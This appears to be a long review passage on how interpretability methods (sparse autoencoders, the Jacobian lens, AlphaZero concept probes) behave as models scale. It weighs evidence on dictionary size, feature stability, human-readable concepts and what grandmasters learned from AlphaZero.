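In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used an SAE to find interpretable features in a transformer with a single layer. A major concern at the time was that the method would not scale to the models people actually use. Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized production model. Their SAEs worked on the activations halfway through the model. The training objective was the standard one, except that the sparsity penalty multiplies the strength $z_i$ of each entry by the length of its direction $d_i$:

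$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \lVert d_i\rVert$$

This prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by making every strength small and every direction long. Model size enters only through the activations $h$, which contain more numbers in a wider model and may encode more. The dictionary size is $n$.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the same model, with about one million, four million and 34 million entries. Each used fewer than 300 entries per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. An entry for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to pictures as well as text, although the training data was only text. The share of dead entries, which never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, rose from 2% in the smallest dictionary to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore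 had 32 times as many entries as the smallest but only about 11 times as many working ones.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4. They replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps the $k$ strongest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses how many are active. They also made some changes to the training that kept the share of dead entries to 7%, when it could reach 90% without such measures.

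These results answered the original concern that the method might not work on large models. They are harder to use for comparing models by size, partly because Anthropic did not disclose Claude 3 Sonnet's size. Researchers outside the companies depend on open releases. One of the largest is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025 for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Most detailed measurements of how dictionaries behave come from much smaller models.

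### What a larger dictionary buys, and what a larger model costs

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 dictionaries. The error is a fraction of what one would get by always predicting the average activations:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

For 32 active entries, this simplifies to

$$L(n,32) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.16} + 0.20$$

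The error is about 0.36 with a million entries and about 0.30 with 16 million. Only the first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and halving it takes a dictionary about 70 times as large. The second term stays constant, which sets a floor on the error. If the fit holds, no dictionary, however large, could explain more than about 80% of the variance in GPT-4's activations with 32 active entries. Gao and colleagues had not been sure that there would be a floor. They suggest that the activations may contain noise, or structure that a sum of a few directions cannot capture.

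Dictionaries trained on different data follow a similar curve. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports exponents between 0.12 and 0.18 for text embeddings, which are single lists of numbers that each summarise a whole passage. In both studies, the error falls faster with dictionary size when more entries are active. The exponents are not strictly comparable because only Gao and colleagues' formula includes an error floor, but researchers can reasonably expect to see the same general shape again.

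To measure the effect of model size, Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With the number of active entries, $k$, fixed at 32, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Part of this difference may come from fixing $k$. If a larger model represents more things at once, 32 entries are a tighter limit for it, and the difference might be smaller if $k$ grew with the model.

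The part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct matters for behaviour. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from their 16-million-entry dictionary, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on the zero-replacement scale, which also made Kim and colleagues' shared SAE look better than it was.

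### Rare concepts need larger dictionaries

*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that its largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them when asked and name tens of streets in many. Rarer concepts were more likely to be missing. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of getting its own entry when its frequency in the training data was slightly below one divided by the number of working entries. With 12 million working entries, that is about once in 12 million tokens, or a little less often. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need around a billion working entries to have an even chance.

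The model can still know about a borough that has no entry in the dictionary, because a combination of other entries can represent it. It is also unclear whether a concept's frequency in the model's training data or in the SAE's determines whether it gets an entry. The SAEs were trained on nearly the same mixture of text as the model, so the two frequencies were almost identical. If the SAE's own data matters more, a researcher who cares about a rare concept could get an entry for it by including more text about it.

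When a feature is missing from a toy network's dictionary, that is fairly good evidence that the network doesn't represent it, since the dictionary may be large enough to cover everything the network represents. It is weak evidence in a model that represents far more rare facts than any dictionary has room for. Some of what people most want to find in a powerful model, such as a plan it represents only under unusual conditions, could be very rare in ordinary text, so a dictionary might miss it.

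### One concept at three dictionary sizes

Even a concept common enough to get a dictionary entry can appear in different forms. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on the output of two text-embedding models. One concept they followed in Google's gemini-embedding-2 was "begins with the letter 'a'".

If a model has one direction for an initial "a" and another for each longer beginning, such as "ab" or "ap", then an input that begins with "ab" contains both the "a" and "ab" directions. If the dictionary has room for only one entry, the best choice points mostly along "a" and fires on all these inputs. With room for a few more, it is better to merge directions, so that one entry represents "a" plus "ab" and another represents "a" plus "ap", because each input then needs one active entry instead of two. A still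 larger dictionary can have separate entries for "a", "ab" and "ap".

Feature splitting is the division of a broad entry into narrower ones. In absorption, a related effect, the broad entry survives but fails to fire on cases that a narrower entry covers. For instance, an entry that seems to stand for mathematics may not fire on algebra. The measurements for the general "a" entry show both the loss and the recovery. Each figure is the share of inputs beginning with "a" on which the entry fired.

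| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate entries fired on 87% of the "ab" inputs, 89% of the "ap" inputs and 78% of the "as" inputs. Someone labelling the general entry from its strongest examples might well write "begins with a". That label would be wrong for most inputs that begin with "ab", though it would be nearly right in the largest dictionary.

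Peng and colleagues also changed the limit on active entries, $k$, allowing 32 in the two smaller dictionaries and 128 in the largest. When they raised the limit to 128 in the smaller dictionaries, the dip disappeared. They think splitting may come mainly from setting this limit too low. A different $k$ might have kept the general concepts that growing the dictionary appears to destroy when only the first two rows are compared.

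In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues drew a more sceptical conclusion from splitting. They argued that SAEs do not find canonical units, a single set of basic features that every good dictionary would recover. They could often break down the entries of a large dictionary further. For example, an entry for Einstein combined "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". On this view, the number of features a model has depends on the choice of dictionary.

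Peng and colleagues can explain such entries as temporary mixtures that separate in a larger dictionary. Their middle "ab" entry is close to a mixture of the largest dictionary's "ab" and "a" entries, with weights of 0.85 and 0.36. But they used the largest dictionary's entries as proxies for basic features, so their analysis assumes that those entries are basic. An even larger dictionary might split them again.

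### Whether two dictionaries agree

In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs twice, changing only the random seed. In large SAEs, only about 30% of the features in one dictionary had a match in the other. If SAEs recovered the model's own units, the two dictionaries should have been roughly the same.

Peng and colleagues offer a theory in which this instability is compatible with real underlying features. They assume that the model's representation is a sum of a few "atoms" from a very long list. Rank the atoms by how often they occur, and let $p_i$ be the frequency of atom $i$. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data, a well-trained dictionary of size $m$ recovers every atom for which

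$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant. In words, an atom is safe if it is common compared with all the atoms that do not fit into the dictionary put together. Larger dictionaries should then keep the common atoms and add rarer ones, and two dictionaries should agree on whatever is common in both their training sets.

The theorem's guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall with rank $i$ as $i^{-1.5}$, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows with the cube root of the dictionary's size, so a dictionary 1,000 times as large guarantees only ten times as many. The experiments matter more than the proof because SAEs in simulations recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees.

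Two directions counted as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 entries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries of 16,384 entries were also trained on five different collections of text. Between 25% and 57% of their directions matched across collections under exclusive matching, which accepts a pair only if neither direction has a second candidate. The match rate for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance one after another, never exceeded 15%.

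These matches are very unlikely to be accidents, since two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The comparison with PCA is less impressive than it looks, because when two directions carry nearly the same variance, small differences in the data can make PCA return a different pair from the same plane. Individual PCA directions can therefore fail to match even if the two collections are much alike.

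At most 57% of directions matched across collections, so at least 43% had no match. Some of the unmatched directions presumably represent topics that are common in one collection and rare in the other, as the theory predicts. Others may differ for the same reason that training runs with different seeds do. Training with two seeds on one collection would help separate these causes.

Paulo and Belrose's 30% figure and Peng and colleagues' results do not necessarily conflict. Peng and colleagues found that common features were more likely to persist in larger dictionaries and to match across collections, and a very large dictionary consists mostly of rare features. They also studied embeddings, whereas most interpretability research uses activations from inside a language model, where much of what is active may concern the next few words. They name the residual stream as the natural next test.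 Until someone runs that test, it would be premature to treat an entry in a language model's dictionary as stable on the basis of the theory.

### What the extra entries do

There are two reasons to think that some of the extra entries in a larger dictionary don't represent new concepts.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how reliably a dictionary entry activates on texts similar to those that activate it. For each entry, they collected 15 activating passages, had a language model write ten new passages with the same properties, and counted how many of the new passages activated the entry. The procedure doesn't use labels, so a badly worded label can't cause a low score.

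In Gemma Scope, an earlier set of open SAEs from Google DeepMind, average sensitivity on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 entries and 0.85 to 0.87 for those of about a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. Sensitivity also fell with dictionary size in seven other kinds of SAE, including one designed to prevent problems of this sort, on both Gemma and Pythia-160M. A high interpretability score did not guarantee high sensitivity, since 82 of 1,347 entries that scored at least 0.9 in an automated test of interpretability fired on half or fewer of the new passages.

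The new passages may have failed to activate their entries because they were poor imitations of the real examples. To check, people rated 62 of these passages, along with some that did activate their entry, without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the non-activating passages indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the activating ones. This experiment doesn't show whether the entries are unreliable or follow a distinction that human readers don't notice.

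Tian and colleagues could test only dictionary entries that fired often enough and still fired on shortened passages. This excluded 51% of entries in the smaller Gemma Scope dictionaries and 79% in the largest. The averages therefore describe entries that fire more often, and nobody knows how the rest would score.

The second reason concerns features with more than one dimension. Some features may form a curve or a surface, like the circles on which networks place numbers in modular addition. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points from a circle. Four dictionary entries could reconstruct the circle fairly well, but the SAE kept lowering its loss by using more and narrower entries, and the circle had room for dozens. In an SAE trained on a real model, those entries would be unavailable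 for rarer features.

Their model of the trade-off has two parameters. The frequency of the feature at rank $i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on any one feature falls as $m^{-\beta}$ when the SAE gives it $m$ entries. The number of features that a dictionary of $n$ entries discovers is then

$$D(n) \propto \begin{cases} n & \text{if } \alpha < \beta \\ n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} & \text{if } \beta < \alpha \end{cases}$$

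In the first case, extra entries mostly go to new features. In the second, a growing share goes to features the dictionary already covers. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. The effect can be severe even if only one feature is a manifold. In one such simulation, a dictionary with 100 million entries found three million features.

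Michaud and colleagues do not claim that real SAEs are in the second case, and two of their findings give reason to doubt it. When the points varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could vary in intensity, the SAEs stopped improving after about two entries per dimension. They also found few entries in Gemma Scope that pointed in almost the same direction as another, and we would expect more of these if many entries were covering one small surface.

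Their estimate of $\alpha$ seems to contain an error that makes the problem look worse. They measured how quickly the activation frequency of Gemma Scope entries falls with rank, obtained exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, and inferred an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the exponent as $-(1+\alpha)$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative and put these SAEs in the first case. They also say that the frequencies of entries may not reflect the frequencies of features well, partly because of absorption. For now, the manifold account is a reason to check what the entries of a very large dictionary are doing, but there is little evidence that they are being wasted on this scale.

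### Features tied to a single word

All the evidence since the London boroughs comes from changing the dictionary while the model stays the same. There is much less on the reverse, and the most specific estimate is fragile. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied entries that respond to one word and its variants, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular". To qualify, an entry's strongest activation had to exceed the next by a clear margin, and at least 60% of its top 20 activations had to come from the same word. By their count, the share of such entries was 1.48% in GPT-2 small, 0.47% in the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 0.14% in the nine-billion-parameter one. A power law through these points gives

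$$\text{share} \propto N^{-0.51}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. Since $10^{-0.51}$ is about 0.31, single-word entries would be about a third as common in a model ten times as large.

The power-law fit rests on three models. Cho and colleagues call it descriptive and point out that three points cannot distinguish a power law from other curves. The numbers have other problems too, but the idea behind the fit is plausible, because a larger model may devote more of its representation to context and less to the identity of individual words.

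One problem is that the larger models have smaller dictionaries relative to their activation dimensions. GPT-2 small's dictionary has 32 entries per activation dimension, while the two Gemma dictionaries have about seven and fewer than five. Cho and colleagues found that the share of single-word entries in GPT-2 small rises with dictionary size, from 0.8% at four entries per dimension to 1.48% at 32. If the same relation holds in Gemma, going from 32 entries per dimension to seven would cut the share by about a third with no change in the model. That is too little to explain the whole decline, but it means the exponent reflects both model size and relative dictionary size.

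The percentages may also use different denominators. The 1.48% for GPT-2 small is a total of 364 entries across all 12 layers, divided by the dictionary size of one layer. Dividing by the entries of all 12 layers gives 0.12%. The 0.47% for the smaller Gemma model cannot have been calculated the same way as the 1.48%, because Cho and colleagues give 0.50% for its first layer alone, and adding layers could not lower a total. If it is an average over layers, the comparable figure for GPT-2 small is 0.12%, so the share of single-word entries rises from GPT-2 small to the smaller Gemma model. That would leave only the drop from 0.47% to 0.14% between the two Gemma models as evidence for the trend, which Cho and colleagues consider the cleanest comparison.

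The SAE's training recipe can matter as much as model size or dictionary size. Cho and colleagues removed single-word entries from the activations and measured how far each word fell in the model's ranking of possible tokens, read from the same layer. In the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, 91% of words kept roughly their old rank when the entries came from Gemma Scope, but only 68% did when they came from an SAE with a different recipe. A researcher would therefore infer considerably more redundancy in the model from the first set of entries than from the second. Their largest contrast, a 46-fold difference in single-word entries between SAEs for Gemma and Llama models, depends heavily on the detection method. They found almost no such entries in the Llama SAEs with the method behind that figure, but 0.27% of entries qualified under another of their methods.

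### Which habits a change of scale unsettles

Premise 2 holds for some broad regularities. Reconstruction error falls along a similar curve in very different settings, and common concepts get dictionary entries before rare ones. A researcher who learned these patterns on small models has good reason to expect them in larger models, although the constants will differ.

Intuitions about individual dictionary entries transfer poorly. People who work mainly with one dictionary on one small model easily come to treat its entries as parts of the model, and to think that the model has one feature for one concept and four for another. Those counts depend on the dictionary size, the limit on active entries, the training recipe and the seed. If a small model's dictionary has one "deception" entry and a large model's has a dozen, the difference may reflect a larger dictionary rather than a richer concept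 of deception.

Intuitions about good coverage are equally unreliable. When a dictionary accounts for nearly everything in a small network, researchers can get into the habit of explaining behaviour by listing the active features. In a larger model, such a list omits more, and the omissions are likely to include rare concepts, which may be what the researchers were looking for.

Distrust of labels, on the other hand, becomes more useful as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues describe an entry that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A common automated test gives the label "stop" a high score, because the label fits every case in which the entry fires and the test does little to penalise it for the many other uses of "stop" on which the entry does not fire. They expect such errors to get worse as entries become narrower. Tian and colleagues' low-sensitivity entries would mislead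 in the same way, since each is active on fewer texts than its examples suggest. The lesson of Bolukbasi and colleagues' neurons therefore applies to larger dictionaries too, and a more specific check is to test the label on texts that fit it but were not among the top examples.

Other checks are harder at scale. The best way to test whether a claim depends on the dictionary is to train another one, with a different seed and size, and see whether the claim still holds. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens an SAE needs grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of dictionary entries. Since training compute is proportional to the number of entries times the number of tokens, doubling the dictionary roughly triples the compute. Researchers who study GPT-2 small can routinely repeat their SAE experiments, but for the largest models they will often have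 to judge a result from the only dictionary that exists.

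## Whether stronger systems use mechanisms and concepts that people do not recognise

Premise 3 extends the first two premises to systems far stronger than any studied so far, so nobody can test it directly. Indirect evidence comes from a few studies of whether models become easier or harder to interpret as they improve, and from one well-studied game-playing system that is far better than any person.

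### Tasks that small models can already do

Researchers can compare circuits only on tasks that both models can do, so the smaller model limits the choice of tasks, as Tigges and colleagues acknowledged for their Pythia models. If a large model handles an easy task in the same way as a small one, that is weak evidence about how it handles tasks the small one fails, which are the tasks premise 3 is about. This objection applies to nearly all the evidence that circuits recur, and more comparisons of the same kind cannot answer it.

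One reply is that models may build complex abilities from familiar parts. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small includes induction heads, which also exist in much smaller models that cannot do the IOI task. Long reasoning might likewise consist of many simple steps, such as looking up, copying and comparing, that a small model can do individually. If so, researchers who understand these steps in small models are reasonably well prepared to study how larger models combine them.

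Researchers could test these two views by computing a score like the one Tigges and colleagues used for the IOI task, which measures the share of an effect that comes from heads of the expected types. They would compute it on a series of increasingly hard tasks, including some that only the larger models can do. If models build new abilities from old parts, the score should stay high as the tasks get harder, and ablating a familiar part should cause the particular failure expected from its role. If stronger models develop new mechanisms, the score should fall, and more of the effect should come from components that fit no known type. The comparisons across sizes could not serve as this test because they began with tasks that the smaller models had already learned.

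Even a high score would not fully settle the question, because a researcher might recognise every part of a strong model's computation and still misunderstand what the parts do together. The Clock and the Pizza, for example, both represent numbers on a circle but combine them differently.

### Two expectations about stronger learners

Without direct evidence, researchers have relied on general arguments about what capable learners will come to represent. The more optimistic one is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, set out to measure. Its starting point is that, for many parts of the physical world, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away. If $X$ is the full state of one part, $Y$ is something distant from it, and $f(X)$ is the summary, then

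$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X))$$

For example, $X$ might be the position and speed of every molecule of gas in a cylinder. To predict how hard the gas pushes on a piston, an engineer needs only a few quantities, such as the gas's temperature, volume and amount. Any learner that has to predict this force has a reason to find those quantities. Wentworth proposes that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds and machines converge on approximately the same ones.

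There are reasons to doubt the strong form of the hypothesis. People have nearly identical brains, but their languages divide up colours differently and their academic fields describe the same events in different terms. Today's models also learn mostly from text and pictures that people made, so the concepts they share with people may be inherited from that data.

The hypothesis would not establish premise 3 even if it were true. It implies that a strong system will have most of our concepts, but the system could also have many that we lack, and a reviewer needs to know about those too.

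*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports Olah's suggestion that interpretability falls, rises and then falls again as models get stronger. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to read. Somewhat stronger models are harder to read because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. As capacity grows further, the concepts become clearer. Olah's example is that the image network InceptionV1 is more interpretable than the older AlexNet. He expects this to continue until around human-level performance, after which he thinks the concepts will remain crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

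Hubinger stresses that this is his interpretation of Olah's views. He himself thinks the final decline in readability depends on who does the reading. For an "amplified" overseer, meaning a person helped by AI systems, readability might keep rising or at least level off. That may be right, but it gives little support to the argument about reviewers, because the overseer would be relying on the AI systems just when the concepts became unfamiliar to the person.

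Both views predict that models will have more recognisable concepts as they improve, up to roughly human level. Finding such concepts in today's language models therefore does not show which view is right about stronger models.

### Whether explanations must become too complex

A more pessimistic view is that better systems need more complex explanations, which eventually become useless to people. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. He accepts that current approaches may fail and treats the objection as a reason to look for better ones.

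This is a good reason to continue the research, but it does not show that the explanations will be simple. The mechanisms that need explaining emerged during training, even though people designed the architecture and the training procedure. Biology is also a mixed precedent for the argument about reviewers, because biologists have learned a great deal about complicated organisms, but largely by studying those organisms as well as simpler ones.

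The objection also combines two problems, that an explanation may be very long and that it may use concepts people do not have. Hubinger reports that Olah expects a full account of a network to resemble an enormous computer program, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, that people could still understand. Checking such an explanation would take a lot of work, but experience with small models would help with each piece. That experience might not help at all with a short explanation built on an unfamiliar concept.

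### How well people understand units in nine vision models

If Olah's curve is right, models should become easier to read for a while as they become more capable, and researchers can test this on existing models. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel did so in a large experiment with human participants, reported in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They had two reasons to expect an improvement: models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and larger models should need superposition less.

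The study covered nine image models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had trained on about one million images and others on 400 million. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each model, where a unit is a single neuron or one output channel of a layer. For each unit, crowd workers saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then saw two new images and had to say which activated the unit more. Random guesses would be right half the time. Thirty people judged each unit, and the experiment collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people.

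When the examples were natural photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and none of the newer models was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. People scored slightly worse on the most recent designs. When the examples were artificial images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible, people scored lower on every model, and their scores seemed to decline as the models' accuracy increased. Units were no easier to understand in models whose decisions were more like people's.

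This is evidence against a steady rise in readability, but it does not refute Olah's original example, because AlexNet was not among the nine models. His comparison ends with InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which is where the experiment begins. The experiment showed no further improvement from there.

The 80% figure also makes the units look more understandable than they are. In the main experiment, one of the two new images was among those that activated the unit most in the whole collection, and the other was among those that activated it least. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme images, the scores fell sharply. A person can also choose correctly because an image looks like the examples, without knowing which property activates the unit.

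The result may reflect the behaviour of individual neurons more than the clarity of the model's concepts. If a model spreads its features over many neurons, it could develop clearer concepts while its individual neurons stayed as confusing as before. Repeating the experiment with SAE features would be a better test, although the choice of dictionary would then affect the outcome. The largest model in the study is tiny by current standards, so the study provides evidence only about the rising part of the curve, not about systems that exceed people.

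### Features that languages share

Evidence from language models is more encouraging. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. In one experiment, they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in several languages. According to Anthropic's summary, the same core features for smallness and for opposites became active in each language and triggered a feature for largeness, and the model then translated that concept into the language of the question.

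The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. A model that uses one concept for "small" and its French equivalent is easier to understand than one with a separate mechanism for each, because researchers have fewer mechanisms to learn. In this respect, the larger model represented meaning more as people do, as both Wentworth's and Olah's views would predict.

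The comparison covers only two models, and part of the difference could come from how researchers trained the dictionaries of features. The task is also easy, so the selection objection applies. The larger and smaller models differed in how much the languages shared, which gives no evidence about how a model represents tasks that only a strong model can do.

The sharing also does not seem to depend on one language dominating the training data. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different mixtures of English and other languages, and found shared representations and consistent circuits even when no language dominated. This makes it less likely that the models translate everything into English. The wider worry about inherited concepts remains, because people wrote the text in every language.

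### A workspace first reported in large models

If stronger models develop new mechanisms, researchers should sometimes find one in a large model that they had not seen in small ones. A recent candidate comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), in which Wes Gurnee and colleagues argue that models hold a small set of concepts in a form that many parts of the network can use. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for reasoning and speech once the brain broadcasts it widely.

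They found these concepts with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates how a small change to the activations at layer $\ell$ would, on average, change the activations at the final layer, from which the model produces its next word:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every token position $t$ in them, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It counted to five, but in the middle layers the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

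The researchers call combinations of a few such word directions the J-space. When they suppressed it, the model could still write fluently and handle routine processing, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Readable content appeared only after roughly the first third of the layers. In the last few layers, the word the model was about to produce replaced it.

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large commercial models, but one experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's line of smaller models. They trained it to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its average dishonesty score without interruptions then fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and removing the J-lens directions for the related words brought it back to 0.22. This suggests that the same kind of representation matters in Haiku, but the experiment did not compare models of different sizes.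 The researchers say they do not know how the workspace changes with model size, or whether smaller models have one.

Later studies have begun to fill this gap. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a clear distinction between early and late layers in an open eight-billion-parameter model that processes images and text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses bias-corrected CKA, a similarity measure, to compare the J-space of 23 models from five families. Across 207 pairs of models from different families, similarity in a late layer rose by 0.052 for each tenfold increase in size (95% interval 0.022 to 0.087). Most of the increase occurred below about one billion parameters.

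Part of what Gurnee and colleagues described in large models therefore seems to exist in much smaller ones too. If researchers have reported a mechanism only in large models, that may be because nobody has looked for it in smaller ones. The levelling-off above a billion parameters also slightly supports premise 3, since there was no sign that larger models were becoming less alike.

However, this evidence mostly concerns geometry. Two models can arrange their word directions similarly even if only one reasons with those directions. The late layer in the size comparison was 87% of the way through each model, and this close to the output the lens approaches the model's ordinary way of choosing words. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect similar vocabularies. A better test would be to suppress the J-space in models of several sizes and check whether this damages the same kinds of reasoning.

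The lens is also a poor tool for discovering concepts unlike ours. It has one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, so it describes an activation in words that people already use. Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of some of its readings. They suggest three possible causes: noise in the method, concepts that take more than one token to name, and real content that they failed to recognise. We would expect the third if the model had concepts unlike ours, but so far nobody can distinguish it from the other two.

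Averaging further limits what the Jacobian lens can detect. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) shows mathematically that the lens favours directions whose effects grow through the layers, stay roughly constant across token positions and are consistent across contexts. Ostrow takes no position on whether such directions form a workspace. By this analysis, averaging would tend to hide a mechanism that matters only in one specialised kind of problem, even if a strong model depended on it there.

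### Human concepts in a system that never saw a human game

Chess is the best-studied domain in which a system surpasses people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself, so it cannot have inherited human concepts from its data. This makes it a cleaner test of natural abstraction than a language model. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. Many of these concepts became predictable around the time in training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing quickly.

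People and AlphaZero evidently arrived at many of the same concepts. But like any probe, the method could find only concepts that the researchers thought to look for, and it does not show that AlphaZero uses them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have, then tried to teach them to some of the strongest players in the world.

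AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search that explores possible continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that when it prefers one continuation to another, some concept explains the preference. They looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations along which the chosen continuation always scores at least as high as the rejected ones:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \text{ and } j$$

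Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation after $t$ moves of the chosen continuation, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ is the activation at the same depth in an inferior continuation that branches off at move $j$. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, favours a direction that uses few neurons. A vector of zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so the actual calculation has to exclude it. For concepts such as avoiding a threat, where the better plan prevents something, the inequality is reversed.

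To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used positions where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. At that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. The researchers then applied two filters to the directions they found.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It was trained on some of these positions and tested on others. Students improved much more when trained on the concept's positions than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

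The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network, and found the main directions of the activations in each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from the grandmasters' games, no matter how many directions were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters.

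Separate evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something new comes from counting the independent directions that its activations span. In a late layer, they spanned 8,269 directions for positions from AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for positions from human games, even though the human positions were slightly more varied as inputs. The difference is about 5%, and a direction is only a rough stand-in for a concept, so the comparison does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people lack.

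### What four grandmasters learned

Each of the four grandmasters first looked for the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new positions for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which positions belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

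| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small for the counts they give. If eight rises and two falls add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 times its standard error, rather than seven times. The result is still evidence of learning, but weaker evidence than the published standard error implies.

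It is also unclear what the players learned. The grandmasters had no comparison group, unlike the students in the first filter, whose comparison group trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters may have learned to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation, but they think players this strong already look for such moves. Comparison with a second group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would show how much of the improvement was specific to the concepts.

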